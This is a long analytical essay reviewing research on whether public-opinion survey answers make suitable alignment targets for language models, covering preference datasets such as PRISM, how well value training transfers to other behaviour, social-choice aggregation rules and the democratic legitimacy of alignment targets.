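When people do choose, agreement seems to matter more. In an experiment in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people held short conversations with a sycophantic AI, a neutral one and one that challenged them, then picked the one they would most like to keep talking to. The sycophantic AI was chosen by 54.6%, compared with the third expected by chance. Those who chose it tended to say that it understood them best, but they were no more likely than others to say that it gave the most useful advice. They may have been responding to warmth as much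 as to agreement.

People often prefer one AI response to another for reasons unrelated to their opinions. Fradkin, Si and Zervas (2026), in *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses*, analyzed 128,317 votes from Arena, a website where visitors compare two anonymous responses. Voters valued accuracy, as scored by another AI model, more than any other attribute. They also differed in their tastes for length, tables and other matters of style, which opinion surveys don't ask about. In simulations, a system that picked the best of ten responses using only the prompt beat the best single model 54% of the time. Using the user's tastes as well raised this to 65%. In 32% of the votes, people declared a tie or rejected both responses, which a survey-derived pair can't represent.

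### What datasets of AI responses record

*The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, by Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), links people's ratings of AI responses to detailed profiles of the raters. In late 2023, 1,500 participants born in 75 countries filled in a questionnaire and then held 8,011 conversations with 21 language models. They wrote their own prompts, and the instructions steered about two thirds of the conversations toward their values or a controversial subject. Up to four models answered the opening prompt, and the participant rated each response on a slider from "terrible" to "perfect", stored as a number from 1 to 100. Unlike survey answers, these ratings record how much better one response seemed than another, although different participants may use the slider differently.

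The questionnaire asked participants how they wanted an AI to behave. On average, they rated the importance of factual, fluent and helpful responses between 86 and 89 out of 100. They gave alignment with their values an average of 54, with answers spread widely around the middle. Many participants evidently don't think it matters much whether a chatbot's responses reflect their values.

After each conversation, participants also rated their reasons for preferring the winning response. These ratings correlated only weakly with what the same people had called important in the questionnaire. That is discouraging for surveys about political opinions, which have less to do with chatbots than this questionnaire did. But the later ratings bunched near the top of the scale, which tends to weaken correlations, and Kirk and colleagues suggest that the conversations, models or task design may also have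 contributed.

Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026) describe a larger dataset than PRISM, Community Alignment, in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*. It contains 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 paid annotators in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Two thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English. Annotators explained their choice in 44% of all comparisons. At least ten people judged the responses to each of 2,582 shared prompts, so researchers can see how a group divides over the same responses, as they can with a survey question. This is difficult in PRISM because participants wrote their own prompts.

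In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) had 1,095 people in the United States and Germany rate responses to gender-related prompts. Ratings differed on 85% of the responses, but this counts even the gap between "agree" and "strongly agree" as disagreement. Conservatives rated the responses as more emotionally aware than liberals did, and men rated them as less toxic than women did. But within each group, agreement on toxicity was only 0.33 to 0.44 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, so knowing someone's group helps fairly little in predicting how they will judge a particular response. Keeping every rating in the training data reduced a model's toxicity by about 53% more than training on majority votes.

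| Data | Participants | What they judge | Typical number per person | Topics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew's American Trends Panel | Random sample of US addresses | Short printed answers | Varies, linked across surveys | Chosen by the pollster |
| PRISM | Paid online participants, with US and UK samples matched to the census | Up to four AI responses, on a slider | 19 comparisons | Chosen by participants, mostly values and controversies |
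| Community Alignment | Paid annotators, with a balanced subset of 2,215 | Four AI responses, choosing the best | 67 comparisons | Everyday requests, some shared and some their own |
| Ali and colleagues | Paid online participants | One AI response, on five scales | 25 ratings | Gender |

Surveys have better samples, but the other datasets record people's judgments of AI responses, which are more relevant to this question. According to Stray and colleagues, Community Alignment has no political prompts and PRISM doesn't record participants' positions on issues. Neither dataset can therefore show whether people choose responses that express their political opinions.

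#### Responses that are too alike

A user's choice between responses can reveal a preference only if the responses differ in the relevant way. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a user who writes that they are struggling with a loss. If every response offers secular advice, a religious user's choice can't show that they wanted spiritual comfort.

To measure the problem, Zhang and colleagues used two dimensions derived from the World Values Survey. One runs from traditional to secular-rational values. The other runs from survival values, which stress economic and physical security, to self-expression values. When a model produced four responses independently, on average only 15% of the sets of four included a traditional response and 30% included one expressing survival values. Asking a single model to write four responses "that represent diverse values" raised these figures to 60% and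 53%. Community Alignment uses this approach for three of the four responses to each opening prompt.

The difference had a large effect on training. Zhang and colleagues had an AI judge relabel PRISM's opening responses as if one person always preferred those expressing a particular value, such as the more traditional response. Models fine-tuned on these labels beat the original model at expressing the chosen value only about half the time, which is the rate expected if training had no effect. With the more varied responses, the win rate rose to between 70% and 90%. The same judge chose the training labels and scored the results, but it did so in both conditions.

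If survey answers fail to predict people's choices in a dataset like PRISM, the reason may be that the AI responses gave people nothing to disagree about. Pollsters avoid this problem by writing answer options that are meant to differ.

#### National values and everyday requests

Zhang and colleagues also ran a separate study with nationally representative samples of 3,000 people in each of the five countries. Each participant saw 20 everyday requests, such as for travel tips or writing help. For each request, they chose among a response from either end of a value dimension, a balanced response and a model's default response.

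The two dimensions capture much of the difference between countries in the World Values Survey, but they didn't explain differences between countries in which responses people chose. The variation in those choices was within countries. A chatbot given the values that a country's people report in surveys could therefore fail to match what they want from it, at least for everyday requests. PLURAL's human evaluation doesn't show whether people would prefer such a chatbot, because its participants judged which response was more typical of their country.

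The default reply won 61% of choices in the United States, 53% in Italy, 51% in France, 45% in Brazil and 35% in India. The main analysis excludes these choices, so an American's position on one dimension is probably based on about three choices. With so few choices, random picking would spread scores widely, so some of the apparent variation within countries may be noise.

Advertising data offer more support for using surveys. In *ALPHA*, Bhattacharyya, Agrawal and colleagues (2026) compared Pew survey answers with the audiences of about 1.5 million advertisements on Meta's platforms. Regions with similar survey answers tended to have similar advertising audiences, with a correlation of 0.87 for regions and 0.65 for groups defined by age and gender. However, an advertisement's audience depends on whom the advertiser and the platform target, not just on who likes it. A correlation between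 groups can also be much stronger than the link between any one person's answers and preferences.

#### Weighting the raters instead

Surveys can also help decide how much weight each rater's preferences should get, and this use doesn't depend on the match rate. Sana, Wu and Wells (2026), in *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, weighted PRISM raters using census figures and a Pew estimate of religious affiliation. The preferences still came from people's ratings of AI responses.

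Their method borrows from citizens' assemblies, which select members by lottery subject to quotas. The software finds panels of 145 raters that match the US population on seven characteristics, including age, education and religion, and designs a lottery over them that gives every rater as fair a chance as possible. One version, the Hard Panel, trains a model with DPO on the ratings of a single panel. The other, the Soft Panel, keeps everybody and minimizes

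(1/k) · Σ πᵢ · Lᵢ, summing over the raters

where k is the panel size, πᵢ is rater i's chance of selection and Lᵢ is the model's average error on that rater's comparisons. Averaging within each rater first stops people who rated more responses from counting more.

Sana and colleagues tested models with 1 to 8 billion parameters against 75 principles that a representative US panel had written for AI. The Hard Panel came first under all six ways of combining the results, and the Soft Panel beat unweighted training. The Hard Panel's lead over the Soft Panel is odd, because the Soft Panel's objective is exactly the average of the Hard Panel's over all possible draws. The lead may be due to chance, since they drew only one panel.

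The panel also includes people from outside the US, because the researchers filled its US quotas from all of PRISM's raters. None of the quotas concerns politics. With 145 people, a share of 50% has a margin of error of about 8 points, not counting any bias from who volunteers.

### From a model's survey answers to its other behavior

Training on survey answers also assumes that changing how a model answers a questionnaire will change what it writes elsewhere. Held-out survey questions don't test this assumption because they have the same format as the training questions.

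Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024), in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, questioned the assumption using the Political Compass Test, an online quiz of 62 statements with four answers from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". When the ten models they tested were not instructed to pick an answer, five of them, including all four versions of GPT, gave one valid answer in total. The highest rate of valid answers for any model was 76%. In a sample of 100 invalid answers, 63 contained arguments for both sides.

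Slightly rewording the instruction also changed answers. Across ten paraphrases, GPT-3.5 agreed with 23 of the 62 statements under some wordings and disagreed with them under others. For example, it agreed that sex outside marriage is usually immoral when asked for its "thoughts", but disagreed when asked for its "view". Answers changed again when Röttger and colleagues let models respond in free text.

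These models are long out of date, but recent work raises the same concern. *Probable but Not Valid* (2026) cites evidence that models' survey answers depend strongly on the order and labels of the options, and that they shift with changes in wording that don't affect people. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) uses more natural conversations and distinguishes declining to answer from answering without taking a position. It counts both as refusals, although the second category would presumably include the balanced replies that Stray and colleagues found people approved of.

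*Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) defends the quiz, arguing that models lean in the same direction across many different tests. The two positions are compatible. In the experiment by Röttger and colleagues, both models tested with paraphrases stayed in the "libertarian left" quarter of the compass even as individual answers flipped. A model's general lean is fairly stable, much as people's averages over many questions are, but preference pairs train a model on individual answers.

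#### Training on one and testing on the other

Nie, Mai and colleagues (2025), in *From Value Conditioning to Behavioral Shift*, tested directly whether changing how a model rates value statements also changes how it judges people's behavior. They fine-tuned three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters to give low ratings to statements expressing one value, such as security or achievement, while keeping their other ratings unchanged. The models then judged posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. If the training carries over, a model trained to give security low ratings should be harsher on someone who protected their own finances by refusing a loan to a struggling friend.

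Judgments moved in the expected direction by an average of 5, 11 and 18.5 points on the researchers' scale across the three models. Lowering security had an effect of 11 to 61 points, while lowering conformity failed in all three models. Part of the gain may come from more neutral verdicts, because the scale gives them half credit. A model that went from 40% for each verdict and 20% neutral to 30% for each and 40% neutral would gain 10 points without taking a side.

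DPO hardly transferred. When the same statements were paired with opposites written by a language model, the average shifts were 1, −4 and 0 points. Nie and colleagues tested only one way of making pairs, and their models picked verdicts instead of writing replies. Still, the result is a reason to doubt that survey-derived pairs will change a model's behavior in general.

There is less evidence on whether people's preferences in conversations predict their survey answers. In one small experiment, researchers used DPO to train four copies of a model with half a billion parameters on PRISM participants' preferences in neutral conversations, one each for the United States, the United Kingdom, Chile and Mexico. They compared the copies' answers with each country's survey answers in GlobalOpinionQA. No copy matched its own country reliably better than it matched the others. A real effect could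 easily have gone undetected because the model was tiny, the conversations were neutral, and there were only about 600 preference pairs per country.

*Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) gave Pew questions to seven reward models, which developers train to predict people's choices between responses. If people choose responses that share their opinions, these models' answers should reflect some of the raters' opinions. When demographic groups were ranked by how closely each model's answers matched theirs, the order was fairly similar across the seven models, with an average rank correlation of 0.67. The closest match was with less educated people from the American South. By contrast, the feedback-tuned OpenAI models that Santurkar and colleagues tested leaned toward the opinions of educated people. The studies used different models and methods, and neither compared a model's answers with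 those of the raters whose choices trained it, so they can't show where either lean came from.

### Asking the same people both

None of these studies had the same people answer survey questions and choose between AI responses on the same topics. Stray and colleagues came closest, but their participants rated single responses rather than choosing between them. *AI and My Values* (2026) compared people's answers to a values questionnaire with the values that a language model inferred from their chats. The correlation was about 0.58, so the chats contain some of the same information as the questionnaire, but the study didn't test which responses people would choose.

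A pollster with a random panel could run the missing study. Participants would answer survey questions on perhaps 20 issues and choose between AI responses to realistic prompts about the same issues. The two tasks would be some weeks apart, in either order, because people who have just stated an opinion may choose the response that agrees with it just to be consistent. For each issue, the researchers would prepare a response for each side, a balanced one and a short factual one. They would check them all for accuracy and keep the first three about the same length. Participants could say that they had no preference, and would see some pairs twice so that the researchers could measure how often their choices changed.

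The main result would be the match rate for each side of each issue, both against the opposing response and against the balanced one. Distinguishing a 55% match rate from chance takes about 780 people on each side. A panel of Pew's size could provide that many on any issue that divides the public fairly evenly. Researchers could also test whether a person's survey answer predicts their choice better than their party, age and preferred response length do.

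Developers could use the match rates to correct survey-derived pairs instead of assuming that everyone wants to hear their own opinion. Where survey answers predicted people's choices between agreeing and opposing responses, but not between agreeing and balanced ones, developers could add balanced responses to the training data and collect people's choices for those pairs directly.

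## Should a population's answers be the alignment target?

Even if everyone preferred the AI response that matched their survey answer, a developer would still have to decide whether a chatbot should give that response. People would still disagree about whether to train a model toward a population's opinions even if a pollster had measured those opinions perfectly, with no sampling error or wording effects.

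### The case for asking the public

One argument for aligning a model to a population's answers is that somebody's opinions will shape it anyway. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that a reward model trained on the pooled labels of unrepresentative contractors doesn't learn society's preferences. Agarwal and colleagues make a similar complaint about PRISM. Although its creators recruited for diversity, over 65% of its participants are white, and over 40% come from the US or the UK. For the survey behind PLURAL, trained interviewers typically met at least 1,200 people face to face in each of 92 countries.

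A survey is also easier to audit. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) argues that the public can understand and debate a published list of principles for an AI more easily than the opaque choices of crowdworkers. Surveys share much of this advantage because Pew publishes its questions, methods and the share of people who gave each answer. But turning answers into preference pairs involves many more choices, and a developer would have to publish those too.

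Steingrüber and Baum (2025), in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, examine the reasons for letting the people affected by an AI decide how it behaves. One reason is the wisdom of crowds. If 101 people vote independently and each has a 60% chance of being right, the majority is right about 98% of the time. But if each has only a 40% chance, the majority is right about 2% of the time, so a larger survey makes a shared misconception look more certain. The argument also assumes that there is a right answer, which is hard to reconcile with the moral uncertainty that makes people want a vote.

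Steingrüber and Baum find an argument about coercion more promising. Nobody can prove which values are correct, so a company that builds its own values into a widely used AI may be imposing them illegitimately. Giving the people affected a say might justify the AI's values politically, even without a philosophical justification.

An opinion poll doesn't quite give people a say in how AI behaves. A woman who tells a pollster that abortion is wrong hasn't said what a chatbot should tell a pregnant teenager, and she didn't know a developer might use her answer to decide that. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) argues that collective control of AI also involves deciding who takes part, which design decisions are open to them and how their input affects the outcome. Survey respondents don't make any of these decisions when developers train a model on their old answers.

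### Opinions as instructions, and majorities that are wrong

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues that a general-purpose assistant should be aligned with the standards of a good assistant, and that preferences are useful as data about those standards but aren't the target themselves. Similarly, most towns expect a librarian to help people find books on either side of a dispute, whatever the residents think about it. The librarian would learn very little about how to do the job from a poll of residents' opinions on the dispute.

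A majority can also be mistaken or unjust. *Position* (Kazeev and Phan, 2026) makes the fullest case against using aggregated preferences as a target. Kazeev and Phan want AI to aim for competence within fixed limits of factual accuracy, honesty and lawfulness, and to adapt to local opinion only inside those limits. They note that the median respondent in rich countries underestimates how many of the world's children are vaccinated. About 30% of adults worldwide believe that raising a child properly requires physical punishment, and in some countries most adults do. In Iraq and Lebanon, fewer than half of respondents say that accepting a bribe on the job is never justifiable.

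Some of their evidence is weaker than it looks. They cite surveys in which about nine in ten people in Iraq, Jordan, Lebanon and Egypt say that getting a job through personal connections is common, and 68% of Europeans agree that bribery and connections are often the easiest way to obtain certain public services. These people are describing how their society works, and many presumably resent it. Even the bribery question has a ten-point scale, so the people who didn't choose "never justifiable" include some who chose the next point on the scale.

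Kazeev and Phan give two replies to the democratic objection: majorities have often endorsed discrimination, and "aggregate preference" in practice means the preferences of whichever annotators a company paid. The second reply has little force against a representative survey, but the first is just as strong.

However, there is a gap in the fixed limits that Kazeev and Phan set. They allow a model to adapt to local opinion where no external benchmark shows one side to be right and both sides respect the limits. They also say that views about gender roles have no external benchmark. They plainly want to exclude misogyny, but it is hard to see how their limits exclude the view that men have more right to a job than women. Excluding that view seems to require a principle of equal rights. *Justice After Identity* (2026) lists fundamental rights and the interests of the most vulnerable as possible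 targets, alongside average opinion, expert judgment and democratic consensus.

### Which questions could set a target

These objections apply to some survey questions much more than to others.

| Type of question | Example | Could the population's answer set a target? |
|---|---|---|
| Factual belief | How many of the world's children are vaccinated? | No, because evidence settles it |
| Self-report | How likely are you to consider an electric vehicle? | No, because it describes the respondent |
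| Policy view | Should doctors be allowed to help terminally ill patients die? | For which positions to explain, but not for which one to favor |
| Moral view | Is it ever justifiable to accept a bribe? | As for policy, but within limits that the majority doesn't set |
| View about AI itself | Should a chatbot share an opinion on abortion? | Yes, more plausibly than for any other type |

For factual questions, Sorensen and colleagues call an answer correct if someone can verify it conclusively or if the overwhelming majority of people from varied backgrounds would agree with it. Under the second test, any misconception that is popular enough would count as correct, so only the first is safe. Beliefs and self-reports are still useful to a developer, for instance for showing which mistakes a chatbot will often need to correct.

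Voters have authority over policy, but they exercise it by electing governments, and a minority is entitled to try to change their minds. A chatbot that argued for the majority view with millions of people would make it harder for the minority to persuade them. On genuine trade-offs, such as economic growth against conservation, Kazeev and Phan favor presenting the range of reasonable views. A survey can help establish that range. It can also improve advice. For example, career advice that assumes everyone puts their own ambitions first will serve people badly where family members depend on one another.

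Some survey questions about AI concern policy, such as whether it is advancing too quickly, rather than how a model should behave. A question about whether a chatbot should volunteer opinions does concern its behavior, and the public could answer that it shouldn't copy theirs. PRISM's participants, for example, rated factual accuracy as far more important than agreement with their own values. Developers have asked the public about model behavior. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* describes a 2023 project in which Anthropic trained a model on principles drawn from public input, and it performed at least as well as one trained on the company's own principles.

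The table applies to a model that speaks to users in its own voice. If the model's job is instead to predict what a population would say, as when a pollster tests a questionnaire on simulated respondents, recorded answers of every type are the right target, including false and prejudiced ones.

Steingrüber and Baum doubt that either experts or the public should decide everything. They suggest dividing the cases between the two, or having the public list the considerations that matter and letting experts add or veto items. Sorting questions by type is one way to divide the cases.

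### PLURAL's contested values

PLURAL reproduces the values that respondents recorded. If someone strongly indicated that bribery is justifiable, or that men should have more right to a job than women, the software generates replies that defend those positions. Agarwal and colleagues say that they do not impose their own values on the dataset and leave it to others to decide how to handle respondents' controversial values.

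Keeping answers that support bribery is reasonable in a record of what people think, because a developer can filter them out but can't restore them once they're deleted. The dataset is less neutral as training data, because every pair has a "preferred" reply. A developer who trains on all the pairs has chosen to teach the values in those replies, perhaps without noticing.

Agarwal and colleagues found that their training barely changed the models' scores for gender egalitarianism, possibly because earlier safety training counteracted it. Matching some countries more closely might mean endorsing unequal rights to work. They ask whether that would represent those countries faithfully or reproduce harmful bias, and it could do both. A model can accurately represent a country's opinion by reporting what percentage of people there hold a view. It doesn't have to advise an employer to act on that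 view, but DPO on PLURAL's pairs teaches it to give such advice.

#### From a group's average to its members

A model that defaults to the average of a user's country may stereotype the user, while one that ignores national differences misses real variation. Agarwal and colleagues consider the boundary between the two ambiguous. Wu and Bodhwani regard demographic labels as tools for defining and auditing a population, and warn against assuming that a group has one canonical viewpoint.

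Group averages are often poor guides to individuals. Suppose that 60% of one group and 45% of another, equally large group hold some opinion. A chatbot that predicts each user's view from the majority view of their group will be right 57.5% of the time. One that ignores groups and predicts that everyone holds the opinion will be right 52.5% of the time. Using group membership adds five percentage points of accuracy, but the chatbot still misjudges more than two users in five, so asking users for their views would usually work better.

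### Combining groups that disagree

If a developer does train one model for everyone, some rule has to combine the groups. In this invented example, the rewards are known and comparable:

| Response | Larger group (70%) | Smaller group (30%) | Average reward | Reward of the worst-served group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 0 | 2.1 | 0 |
| B | 2 | 2 | 2.0 | 2 |
| C | 0 | 3 | 0.9 | 0 |

Average reward selects A, and the worst-served rule selects B. Proportional representation selects A 70% of the time and C 30% of the time.

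*The Sign Estimator* (2025) defends adding up people's utilities with a theorem the economist John Harsanyi proved in 1955. If individuals and society both follow standard rules for choosing under risk, everyone counts equally, and society is indifferent between two prospects whenever every individual is, then society must rank outcomes by the sum of individual utilities. This partly protects a minority with a lot at stake, because a large loss for a few people can outweigh a small gain for many.

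In the table, however, choosing A raises the average by 0.1 but leaves the smaller group with nothing. People who find that unfair may prefer the worst-served rule or something milder. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) discusses Nash welfare, which multiplies people's utilities instead of adding them. It ranks a response worth 2 to everybody above one worth 3 to half of them and 1 to the rest, even though the averages are equal. The worst-served rule gives the worst-off more weight than Nash welfare does, and can let a tiny group with a mild objection overrule everyone else. *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (2026) studies a compromise, the proportional veto, under which a fifth of the population can rule out roughly the fifth of statements it most dislikes.

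#### Why comparisons favor weighted averages

The argument for average reward in the Pew re-analysis rests on a proof by Shirali and colleagues that only weighted sums of the groups' rewards give a well-defined answer from comparison data. Comparisons depend only on differences in reward, so adding 3 to all of the smaller group's rewards would leave every comparison in the example unchanged. All three averages would rise by 0.9, so A would still have the highest. But the lowest group reward would become 3 for A, 2 for B and 0 for C, so a rule that maximizes it would choose A instead of B. The choice under Nash welfare would also change.

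The proof generalizes this example. A trained model's behavior depends on the gaps between the combined scores, so adding a constant to any group's rewards must not change those gaps. The gap between two responses can then depend only on how much each group's reward differs between them. The effect of two successive changes must therefore equal the sum of their separate effects, and under mild conditions only a weighted sum has this property.

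The result assumes, among other things, that nothing in the data fixes a zero point for rewards. A pollster could set one by asking whether each response is better or worse than no reply, then measuring rewards relative to no reply.

Another is that a response's combined score depends only on the groups' rewards for that response. A worst-served rule can avoid this by using regret, which is how far a response falls short of the group's favorite. The largest regret is 1 for B and 3 for both A and C. Adding a constant to a group's rewards doesn't change these figures, so B still wins. The disadvantage is that adding a response can change which of the existing ones wins. A fourth response worth 6 to the larger group and −10 to the smaller would make A the winner, although the rule would never select the fourth response.

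The theorem also doesn't determine the weights. Average reward effectively gives more weight to a group that answers more consistently, because the choice model measures rewards relative to the randomness in people's choices and so makes that group appear to care more. If the smaller group's rewards were twice as large, B would have the highest average, at 2.6. That change wouldn't affect Nash welfare.

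Like average reward, egalitarian rules can't be applied reliably when each person gives only one anonymous comparison. Halpern and colleagues report that two comparisons per person are enough under some conditions.

#### Proportional representation

In *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025) consider a population in which slightly more than half prefer one response to another. Without a penalty for straying from the reference model, both standard reward-based training and Nash learning produce a model that always gives the majority's choice, so a tiny shift in opinion would completely reverse its behavior. They propose instead that a response's probability be at least some fixed fraction of the share of people who like it best. They also want to limit what a group can gain by misreporting its preferences, which would matter if respondents knew their answers trained chatbots.

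The simplest proportional rule picks a person at random and gives their favorite response. Kim and colleagues show that pairwise comparisons don't contain enough information to apply this rule. Suppose half of a population ranks three responses A, B, C and the other half ranks them C, B, A. Every pair is tied, and the favorites are A and C. If the halves instead rank them B, A, C and C, A, B, every pair is still tied, but the favorites are B and C. Kim and colleagues' algorithm therefore works with the range of populations that could have produced the data.

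When a survey question lists its possible answers, the share of respondents who pick each one is the share who rank it first, so a developer who wants proportional representation can use these shares directly.

The rule counts only people's first choices, so B never appears in the example, although both groups like it fairly well. It also treats harmful opinions like any others. If 10% of people defend bribery, one user in ten who asks about it will get a defense of it. Sorensen and colleagues accept this as a limitation of distributional pluralism and suggest allowing only reasonable answers, which again requires a standard other than popularity.

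Shirali and colleagues warn against using a trained model to represent what the public wants, and their warning applies whichever rule a developer adopts. They regard the model as a decision-making tool that may capture patterns in people's choices without reflecting their interests or values.

### Whose answers, and how recent

Pollsters usually survey a country's adults, who may differ from both a chatbot's users and the people its answers affect. Suppose that 80% of women and 40% of men reject the idea that men have more right to a job than women. In a population that is half women, 60% reject it. If three quarters of the chatbot's users are men, only 50% of users reject it, so surveying users instead of all adults lowers the target by ten points. But if an employer asks the chatbot for advice on hiring, the women who apply for work there have the most at stake.

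*Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) proposes that a jury of simulated people choose among a model's responses, and that the jury represent the population affected by the decision. The principle is appealing, but surveys often leave out some of the people affected. Children can't answer a survey of adults about physical punishment, and would-be immigrants can't answer a national survey about immigration. Alignment has to account for their interests some other way, for example through rights that no survey result can override.

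Survey answers also go out of date, and PLURAL's come from interviews between 2017 and 2022. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) simulates an assistant that influences people's values. Each person's values move toward the assistant's stored picture of them, while the assistant updates that picture as the person changes. If the assistant updates slowly and influences people strongly, they adapt too slowly when conditions change. A model trained once on old survey answers is an extreme case because it never updates, and later surveys might record opinions that the model had helped to preserve. The simulations assume this influence instead of measuring it, so they show how values could become locked in but not how likely that is.

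Updating constantly has a drawback too, because opinion can swing after a crisis and then swing back. The jury in *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* has equal numbers of members from each time period, which steadies the result but gives people's past opinions as much influence as their present ones. A developer could instead survey a new sample every year or two and replace the old answers to a question only when the share of people giving each answer has moved by more than the margin of error.
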